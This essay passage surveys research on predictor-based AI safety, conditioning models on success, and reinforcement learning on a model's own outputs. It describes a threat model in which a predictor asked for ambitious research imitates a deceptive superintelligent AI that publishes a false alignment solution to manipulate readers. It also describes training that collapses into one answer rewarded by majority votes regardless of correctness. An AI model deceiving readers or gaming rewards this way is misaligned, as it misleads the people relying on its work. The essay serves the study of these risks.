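Bengio and colleagues agree that this moves the agency elsewhere. The guardrail responds to consequences by design, and the complete system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. They reply that people can read and audit the Scaffold's goals, whereas goals in a network's weights are hidden. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to write the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, such as by taking the least committal forecast about the future. If this means the most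 uncertain forecast, the rule selects 5% over 99% in the bank example but can't choose between the petrol forecasts of 10% and 90%, which are equally uncertain. A rule that picks the forecast leading to less harm can choose between them, but only after people have defined harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect one will do here because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

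*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the separate problem that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such dangerous answers, but it relies on the same Predictor that produced the answer's probabilities, so one error could affect both the answer and the guardrail's assessment of it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

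A reader commenting on the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubted that a strong model of the world could avoid forming hypotheses about itself, and added that errors in such a model could act like persistent goals even if it had no hidden aims. The 2026 version doesn't depend on the Predictor being ignorant of itself, since the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that errors are dangerous only if they are coordinated, an argument that again depends on $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small.

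### What experiments could show

The safety paper relies on argument and proof, without experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies experiment shows that a network can learn to give the answer that would be correct if nobody read it, but the network was simple and had no way to steer anything.

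Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. To check whether the Predictor distinguishes truth from assertion, researchers could ask it whether a claim is true and whether a certain source would make that claim, then see whether the answers differ where they should. They could also reword or translate a statement and see whether the Predictor assigns it a different probability. Another test would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, although the full design starts from a random network because a pretrained model may already have learned to imitate human goals.

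To test the safety bound, researchers could train many networks from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, because dangerous Predictors could be too rare for the search to find and still common enough to matter.

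## Whether asking for a good outcome produces the steps that lead to it

LawZero's Predictor can estimate whether a plan would work, but people still have to come up with the plan. A more direct approach is to tell a model that something turned out well and have it predict what led to that. For example, someone who needs a proof might write "The following proof won a prize" and let a base model continue. Success often follows from good decisions, so a prediction conditioned on success may contain good decisions.

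Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried this on games and simulated robots, where the score shows whether the predicted steps work.

### Asking for a score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on records of play. At each step, the record gives the return-to-go (the total reward still to come in that game), followed by the state of the game and the player's action. A program can calculate the return-to-go at every step because the games are already over. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model, someone enters the return they want as the first return-to-go. If they ask for 100 points and the first action earns 10, the program changes the request to 90 for the next step.

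Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula that such a model would learn from unlimited data:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $g$ is the requested return and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded players took action $a$ in state $s$. The fraction is above 1 for actions that led to $g$ more often than usual. The model therefore imitates the recorded players, but shifts towards actions that tended to come before the requested return.

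Asking for a good outcome can work even if the recorded players played badly. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a player has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the third, which gives a reward only if the player has the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 10,000 random games and then asked for success succeeded 94.6% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for recorded data, succeeded 13.3% of the time.

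The Decision Transformer did worse than conservative Q-learning in some other tests. On the Atari game Qbert, where 100 is a professional player's score, it scored 15.4 and Q-learning scored 104.2. On a simulated running robot, with data from an agent that was still learning, it scored 36.6 and Q-learning scored 46.2.

It isn't clear how much the request itself contributes. In the key game, a model that copied only the successful games did as well, at 95.1%. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated this comparison on nine sets of robot data in which the reward came only at the end. Copying the top 10% of attempts beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine. They suggest that in such tasks the return does little more than identify the good attempts. But conditioning on the return uses all the data, which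 helped in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, where data were scarce.

Random data become a problem when hardly any of the recorded attempts went well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point that wandered at random around a plane. It earned 1 for each step inside a central goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around the goal. A random path that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so very few paths had a positive total. Models trained on these paths never learned to score above zero, whatever return the researchers requested. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

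Conditioning on a whole attempt's return also makes it hard to combine parts of different attempts. Suppose some records show people walking from home to the station and back, and others show people walking from a hotel to the same station and catching a train. A method that values each step separately can work out that someone at home should walk to the station and catch a train. Conditioning on the return only reweights whole attempts in the records, and none of those goes from home to a train.

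Asking for a higher score than any in the data also does not reliably produce one. According to *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the achieved score follows the requested one up to about the best score in the data, then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues did find some extrapolation beyond the data on the game Seaquest.

### The three-cards game

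In Douglas and colleagues' three-cards game, asking the model for a win leads it towards the worse opening, a heart. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and opening with a diamond but choosing a heart later always loses.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Out of 800 games, 400 open with a diamond, and 100 of those continue with two more diamonds and win. The other 400 open with a heart, and 200 of them win. Of the 300 wins, 100 opened with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning plays a diamond first only 1/3 of the time, even though playing three diamonds always wins.

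The model's predictions match its data, in which a random player who opens with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time because a later card usually spoils the game. But the conditioned model wouldn't play that later card. Every recorded win that opened with a diamond continued with two more, so after a diamond the model always plays two more. It therefore chooses its first card as if a random player would finish the game, although it will finish the game itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

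Retraining on the model's own games corrects it. Suppose the conditioned model plays 600 games. It opens with a diamond in 200 and wins them all, and it opens with a heart in 400 and wins 200. Half of the wins open with a diamond, so a new model trained on all 600 games, including the losses, opens with a diamond half the time when conditioned on winning. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond now always leads to a win and a heart does so only half the time.

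| Games used for training | Chance of opening with a diamond, given a request to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1/3 | 67% |
| The first model's games | 1/2 | 75% |
| The second model's games | 2/3 | 83% |
| The third model's games | 4/5 | 90% |

Even the first model plays much better than the random players, who win 37.5% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal way of playing. The theorem covers games with a fixed number of rounds, finitely many states and actions, and a win or loss at the end. It also requires that the original players sometimes took every available action in every state. For a single decision, the probability of an action after $k$ rounds is

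$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,p(a)^k,$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is how often the original players chose the action and $p(a)$ is its chance of winning. The best action eventually outweighs the others, however rare it was at first. But the proof assumes that every model learns the exact probabilities. If only one game in a million ends in a win, even the first round needs an enormous number of games.

They also tried this on noughts and crosses, with a small model trained on all 255,168 possible games. They conditioned it on winning and had it play against random opponents, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. The theorem guarantees that incoherence falls only in the limit, and here the measured incoherence didn't fall steadily and finished slightly above where it began.

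### Success by luck

The three-cards example depends on chance. If the cards alone decided the result, a model that conditioned perfectly on winning would always win, because it would never play a card after which nobody had won. The heart opening is a problem because it sometimes wins by luck, and a lucky win looks the same in the record as a reliable one.

Suppose 1,000 people have £100 each. Half put it in a savings account and end up with £105. The other half spend it on lottery tickets. One in a hundred of these buyers ends up with £5,000 and the rest get nothing, so spending £100 on tickets returns £50 on average.

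| Requested outcome | How often the model buys tickets | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 100% | £50 |
| £105 | 0% | £105 |
| At least £105 | 1% | £104 |

Everyone who ended up with £5,000 had bought tickets, so a model asked for £5,000 buys tickets too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes are random, asking for a high return favours actions that occasionally give very high returns over actions with a high average return. The user can avoid this by asking for £105, but only if they already know that this is the best reliable result.

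In some cases, no request for an outcome gets the model to choose the best steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example, restated here with patients. Suppose 100 patients received a new treatment and 90 of them recovered, while 900 received an old treatment and 90 of them recovered. The old treatment accounts for half of the recoveries only because doctors used it so often, but a model conditioned on recovery still prescribes each treatment half the time. Only 50% of its patients then recover, although 90% would with the new treatment alone.

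Their general result limits how far the average return can fall below the requested one:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded attempts that achieved the requested return. If few attempts achieved it, $1/\alpha$ is large, and even a little randomness can leave the actual return far below the request. If nothing is random after the start and the data include the best achievable return, requesting that return produces optimal play.

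Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data can't solve the problem. In their gambling game, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recorded players chose at random, a third of those who received 1 had taken this gamble. A model that receives a request for 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and average

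$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

This figure stays the same for any amount of data, because the model has learned the correct conditional probabilities.

Their remedy, ESPER, changes the return that a request refers to. It sorts the recorded games into groups that give some information about how the player acted but don't help to predict how the world responded, then replaces each game's return with its group's average. In the lottery example, every ticket buyer, including the winners, would count as having received £50, so a request for the highest value would lead to the savings account.

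Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best, conservative Q-learning won 70% and ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data twentyfold didn't improve the Decision Transformer. However, ESPER has to learn a good model of how the world responds, and it may fail where that is hard.

Facing a weak opponent can also be luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high score in the records may come from the opponent's poor play. An earlier method deals with this by conditioning on the worst-case return, but it computes that return correctly only when the effect of each move is deterministic.

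Conditioning on success is more dependable when the stated success is exactly what one cares about. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between the stated success and the real aim, and shows that when they match, the method makes a cautious improvement on the recorded behaviour. The lottery had such a mismatch, since the request was for £5,000 but the aim was a good average. In the treatment example, recovery was both the request and the aim, and conditioning raised the recovery rate from 18% to 50%. For a single decision, the gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, which in the treatment example is $0.0576/0.18 = 0.32$. The gain can't be negative, but it is small when all the actions work about equally well.

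### Asking for research that nobody has done

Hubinger and colleagues want to use the same method to obtain research. A user could give a model the address of a research forum and a date in 2050, and have it predict what researchers will have posted there. Their main example is research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They suggest that a predictor could speed up work that would otherwise take people decades.

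In a small experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they changed the title to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined one. Attributing the text to a better source produced a more serious attempt, but it couldn't supply a solution that the model was unable to work out.

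In a game, the rules determine whether the predicted steps succeed. In a research report, the model writes both the steps and the result, so the report will probably describe a success whether or not the steps would work. The prompt is an observation conditional, so it can specify what text is observed but not that the steps work.

Luck affects these requests too. Suppose the prompt says that a small team cured a disease within a year. Most teams that succeed so quickly may have been lucky with their first guess. A model that can't tell which guess is right will pick one and say it worked. It would also treat its own guess as evidence of what the team knew, which is a form of self-delusion.

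### Why unlikely requests attract other explanations

A predictor's estimate of who wrote a text depends partly on how impressive the text is. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022. Similarly, the better the research in the prompt, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it.

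Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the model imitating a hostile AI. Suppose the prompt describes a complete solution to alignment that appears within a year. People are unlikely to manage this, so the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive superintelligent AI having published a false solution to manipulate its readers, and then predict what such an AI would write. The result can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent and has never seen text by a hostile AI. They compare the model to a human researcher who does their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should take.

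Bayes' rule, the basis of back inference, shows how this happens. Each explanation's probability is its share of the total chance of seeing the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a chance of 1 in 1,000 to the text being a joke or a false claim, and 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI existing and publishing the text. Assume that these chances are the same for every request and only the chance of people doing the work varies.

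| Described achievement | Chance that people do it | Probability of real human work | Probability of a joke or false claim | Probability of a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful paper within a year | 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| A major advance within a year | 1 in 100 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| A full solution within a year | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| A full solution by tomorrow | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

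The model's estimate for hostile AIs is the same in every row. Their share grows because the main alternative, that people did the work, becomes less likely.

At first, asking for a good outcome raises the probability of jokes and false claims most. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding details to exclude them, such as news coverage, detailed technical reviews, signed endorsements from researchers and a date other than 1 April. These details don't help against a hostile AI that could fake them all. If the details together would accompany a joke or false claim only once in ten million cases, a full solution within a year would be about equally likely to come from human work or a hostile AI, at about 50% each. For a solution by tomorrow, the probability of a hostile AI would be about 99%.

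This limits what one can safely request. Once the described achievement is less likely than a hostile AI that could fake it, the hostile AI becomes the better explanation. The limit depends on the model's probability estimates rather than the user's. If the model assigned hostile AIs a hundred times the probability that the user does, much more modest requests would reach the limit.

### Making the request less surprising

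Describing a world in which people have more time and AI progress is slow can lower the probability of a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues cite a 2022 post by their co-author Adam Jermyn for the idea of conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories. They also consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work.

Such conditions may help even though they are unlikely themselves. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a disaster that halts AI progress for decades, and a 20% chance to people solving alignment during that time. The chance of both is then 1 in 500. If a hostile AI has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and jokes are excluded, its probability after conditioning is about 5%, compared with 50% when the condition is a solution within a year. If the chance of the disaster were only 1 in 100,000, however, the probability of a hostile AI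 would be 98%.

The disaster can only prevent AIs that don't exist yet. If the model assigns some probability to a hostile AI already existing, no later event can rule that out, and the AI might also have faked the reports of the disaster. By the time anyone has a predictor this capable, that probability may be quite high.

Splitting the work into small pieces makes each request more plausible. Users could ask for many short projects at once and have people combine the results. But feeding the result of one request into the next undoes the benefit, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing over a year. Each request also adds a risk that the result comes from a hostile AI. If that risk were an independent 0.9% per request, about one result in 110 would come from a hostile AI on average. The risk wouldn't build up this way if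 the model assigned a probability of 0 or 1 to hostile AIs existing and only its users were unsure.

A more basic problem with the proposal is that people need the research most when AI is likely to go badly, which is also when the predictions are most likely to come from hostile AIs. If AI is likely to go well anyway, predictions of the future are fairly safe, but people have less need of them. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning reduces the overall risk only if careful prompts can keep the predictions fairly safe even when AI is likely to go badly.

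### Conditions that the data cover

Conditioning works better when the request describes something common. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate each passage of a model's training text, for example on whether it was abusive, and marked the passage as good or bad. When the trained model wrote after the marker for good text, it produced up to ten times less unwanted content than a model with ordinary training. Douglas and colleagues cite this work as a successful use of conditioning to steer language models.

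Asking for text that a scorer has labeled good avoids most of the problems above. The training data contain many passages with this label, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. The label also describes the passage itself, so it doesn't depend on lucky events in the world. The scorer may still make mistakes, however. If it labels polite falsehoods as good, a request for good text is partly a request for polite falsehoods.

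A common label also can't do much to raise the probability of a strange explanation. For a condition $x$ and a possible source $s$, $P(x \mid s)$ is at most 1, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid x) \le \frac{P(s)}{P(x)}.$$

If half of all text has the label, conditioning on it can at most double the probability of any source, so the probability that the source is a hostile AI could rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 5,000. Conditioning on something with a one-in-a-million probability could multiply the probability of a source by up to a million.

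Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest listing increasingly unlikely conditions, measuring how much each one improves the model's output, and stopping when the output no longer improves. Past that point, a more ambitious request makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without producing better work. They think even careful conditions can safely elicit only work that some group of humans could conceivably produce, because anything beyond that would almost certainly have come from an AI.

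## What reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs changes

janus's argument that a language model has no incentive to steer depends on training without rollouts. This fits base models, but most of the models people use today have also had reinforcement learning on text they wrote themselves. The consequences of their outputs have therefore helped to shape their weights.

### Scoring whole answers

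In this kind of post-training, the reward for an answer may come from a program that checks a math result against an answer key, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

A simple form of reinforcement learning updates the model much as log loss does. Log loss raises the target's logit by $1-p$, where $p$ is the target's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by that token's probability. This form of reinforcement learning uses the sampled token as the target and multiplies the changes by the answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

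Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The average reward is 0.1. When the model samples B, the advantage (the reward minus the average) is 0.9, and B's logit rises by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. When it samples A, the advantage is −0.1, and B's logit rises by $(-0.1) \times (-0.1) = 0.01$. On average, B's logit rises by $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. If both answers received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

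All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training strengthens an opening that makes success more likely, even though the opening was neither right nor wrong when the model wrote it. The method also avoids the mismatch in the three-cards game, because the model gets credit for games that it finishes itself. However, training rewards only the effects that the score includes, so scoring a model against a mathematics answer key does not reward it for causing a bank run.

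### The penalty for departing from the base model

If training maximised reward alone, the best possible model would write only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, because a model writing poems would produce the same top-scoring poem every time.

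Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the model in training, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the new model's texts. The ideal result is

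$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the example with answers A and B, the penalty determines how far B rises from its original 10%.

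| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of B rise | Ideal probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. At $\beta = 1$, the result is the same as conditioning on an observation that is certain if the answer is B and has a 37% chance if the answer is A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chance under A falls to 0.005%. This reading lets Hubinger and colleagues treat a post-trained model as a predictor that has made one more update, which is small when the penalty is strong.

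The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. To stop a model from swearing, developers can train it, or they can discard every output that contains a swear word and sample again. The second method gives exactly the base model's distribution conditional on not swearing, without changing the model's weights.

### When the reading as conditioning stops being informative

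Any model $\pi$ that can write the same texts as the base model $\pi_0$ is the ideal update on the reward $r(x) = \beta \ln(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$. For example, a model that lies in almost every answer is the base model conditioned on evidence that favours lies. Calling a model a Bayesian update therefore rules out almost nothing unless one also specifies the reward and the size of the update.

In the formula, the size of $\beta$ limits how much training can amplify a behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, no text's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour once in a million times, and that behaviour earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. At $\beta = 1$, its ideal probability is still below 3 in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 2.2%, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it is 99.8%, so what the base model usually did is then a very poor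 guide to what the new model will do.

In practice the penalty can be tiny or absent. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a coefficient of 0.001, which in this formula would multiply the odds of a rewarded answer by $e^{1000}$. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used no penalty. How far the model moves from the base model then depends on how it is trained, including when training stops. Hubinger and colleagues note that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance.

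The reading also needs care when the reward depends on luck, because penalised reinforcement learning and conditioning on the reward can then give different models. In the earlier lottery example, savings returned £105 and tickets averaged £50. With $\beta$ set to £100, penalised reinforcement learning weights each choice by the exponential of its *average* result, and the ideal model saves 63% of the time. Conditioning on the reward averages the exponentials of the individual results. The average for tickets includes $e^{50}$ for the rare £5,000 prize, so the conditioned model almost always buys tickets. The two methods agree when the text alone determines the reward, as it does when a program checks a sum.

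An agent's actions affect what it will observe later, so it may need to try an action to learn from the result. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu point out in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that a popular way of recasting reinforcement learning as inference leaves out the value of this exploration.

### Every next-token model is optimal for some reward

A result from Google DeepMind seems at first to show that language models were agents all along. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare next-token models with models that score a whole response and give it a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning is a model of the second type. They prove that each type can be converted exactly into the other:

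$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{y'} e^{q(s,y')}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible next token, $q$ is its logit and $r$ is its immediate reward. $V(s \oplus y)$ summarises the value of everything that could follow $y$, and is omitted if $y$ ends the response. In reinforcement learning, this is called the soft Bellman equation. It describes the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for varied choices.

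For example, suppose no text earns any reward, and a response can begin with C, which has one possible ending, or D, which has three. The entropy bonus is largest when all four responses are equally likely, so the best policy starts with D 75% of the time. The formula gives this result because $V$ is 0 after C and $\ln 3$ after D. A model choosing one token at a time can therefore account for all the ways a response could continue.

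Blondel and colleagues conclude that teacher forcing doesn't inherently prevent a model from planning ahead, and that failures like the one in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task occur because training doesn't reach the minimum of the loss. But the equivalence is exact only for models that can represent any function. A real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far, which may be very hard. The computation needed to derive next-token logits from scores for whole responses grows exponentially with response length. Their experiments used models small enough to calculate everything exactly.

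The equation gives a reward for *any* next-token model, so none of this shows that a language model has a goal. For the model that writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, using log probabilities as logits makes $V$ always zero, so the rewards are $\ln 0.7 = -0.357$ for A and $\ln 0.3 = -1.204$ for B. Expected reward plus entropy is then 0 for the 70/30 policy, −0.087 for 50/50 and −0.357 for always A. The 70/30 policy is optimal only because we built the reward from its own probabilities.

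A biased coin and a network with random weights are optimal policies in the same sense. Evidence for a goal would have to be something they lack, such as the ability to find a new route to the same result after somebody blocks the old one.

### Using the model's own answers as the target

An answer key restores the outside target that text generation lacks. Since 2025, several groups have tried to train without a key by using the model's own answers to set the target. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each problem 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct. They train on 32 of the responses, giving a reward of 1 to those that match that answer and 0 to the rest.

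With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, even though the model was never given the answers. On MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Gains were also lower on harder problems. A smaller model improved by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 points on the hardest.

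Other methods reward confidence directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including one that uses as its reward the average log probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This reward is the negative of the self-scored loss, under which always writing A and always writing B both get a perfect score. Majority voting has the same weakness, because a model that always gives the same answer to a problem gets the full reward even if the answer is wrong.

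He and colleagues apply the penalty formula to majority voting. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with the majority, the ideal update raises it to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, three ideal updates would raise the majority answer's share from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The share provably converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. In an experiment that used a confidence reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, the model's most probable answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

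### Why wrong votes can still help

After training, Zuo and colleagues' models were more accurate than their original majority votes, which couldn't have happened if training had only made them surer of their favourite answers. The researchers attribute this partly to "lucky hits", in which the majority answer is wrong but other wrong answers still get the right reward. On the AIME problems, the majority was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given.

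That figure can be high even when the vote rewards only wrong answers. Suppose 100 attempts at a problem contain 17 copies of one wrong answer, 10 correct answers and 73 other mistakes that are all different. The vote gives a reward of 1 to the 17 copies and 0 to everything else. An answer key would also give 0 to the 73 other mistakes, so the two agree on 73 of the 100 attempts. Something else must explain how the model learns to solve such a problem.

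Wilson and colleagues find a better explanation in how training on each problem affects the others. Training adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the sum to weights that all the problems share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Updates from correct votes tend to point in a common direction, such as towards sound reasoning, while those from wrong votes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

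In five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from an answer key, within the margin of error, after correcting for noise from the limited sample. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

Errors in the rewards do harm when they push the model's updates in a shared direction. Randomly reversing 30% of the answer key's rewards shrinks the average update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the direction changed completely. Rewarding the majority answer should therefore fail on widely held misconceptions. Even where majority voting and the answer key gave updates in similar directions at every checkpoint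 they examined, training with the answer key ended with better majority answers on new problems.

Votes from other models might avoid errors that one model makes consistently. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model on the majority answer among its own outputs raised its score on MATH-500 by 1.5 points, training on the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5, and training on an answer key raised it by 5.5. However, a model with seven billion parameters gained 9.0 points from its own majority answers, slightly more than the 8.5 it gained from the consensus.

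### How agreement turns into collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that rewards from majority votes at first worked about as well as rewards from an answer key, but the gains didn't last when training continued on a large set of about 17,000 problems. Performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the model's reward jumped. By the end the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question.

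*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sugar to add to 100 g of water to make a solution of a given strength. The model correctly worked out 68.4 g in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

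This is the always-A solution, except that one answer now works for every question. Ordinary generation doesn't push a model towards it, but here the training program repeatedly does.

He et al. tuned the settings of five label-free methods and found that nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. How the runs failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

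Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on two other tests. They suggest that the model overfits a small set of problems without changing its general behaviour.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the collapse to the weights that problems share. A slight push towards one answer on some problems can spread to the others and grow, and this is more likely when there are more problems. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. So shared weights let correct votes on some problems improve the answers to others, but they can also spread a single answer to all of them.

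Making the model explore more only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change their ranking by probability. This kind of exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't correct a wrong majority answer. Correcting it takes information from outside the problem, whether from other problems, other models or a check on the answer.

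### Whether post-trained models still predict

Training on rollouts can also make a model worse at its original task of predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models such as Llama 2 with versions trained on human feedback. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting existing text, including the kind of chat data that post-training is meant to suit. Further training on the test domains didn't close the gap.

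The models trained with reinforcement learning were better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. The 90% row of the earlier table shows the same pattern, with worse predictions of the data but better predictions of the model's own tokens.

Li and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. The post-trained model's responses varied in wording but kept returning to the same long phrases in the same order. For a typical prompt, the most common ten-word stretch appeared in about 60% of the responses. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that the spans work like an outline. They argue that an agent carrying out a long plan needs to know roughly what it will do later, so acting well may always require giving up some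 ability to predict arbitrary text.

These models favour predictable text more than their original data did, which meets the standard for steering in the section on self-fulfilling predictions. But that standard was meant for a model trained only to predict. The rewards are an obvious alternative explanation for these models, because phrases that earned high scores become both common and predictable even if nothing in the network selects for predictability.

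Newer work suggests that the damage to prediction depends on the training method. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards harms calibration. The paper's alternative also trains on rollouts, but it compares statistical features of the model's text with those of real completions, which gives the model an outside target again. It matched reinforcement learning on accuracy and improved the prediction of text. This counts against the idea that learning from one's own outputs necessarily ruins prediction, though Li and colleagues' argument concerned long plans rather than accuracy on tests.

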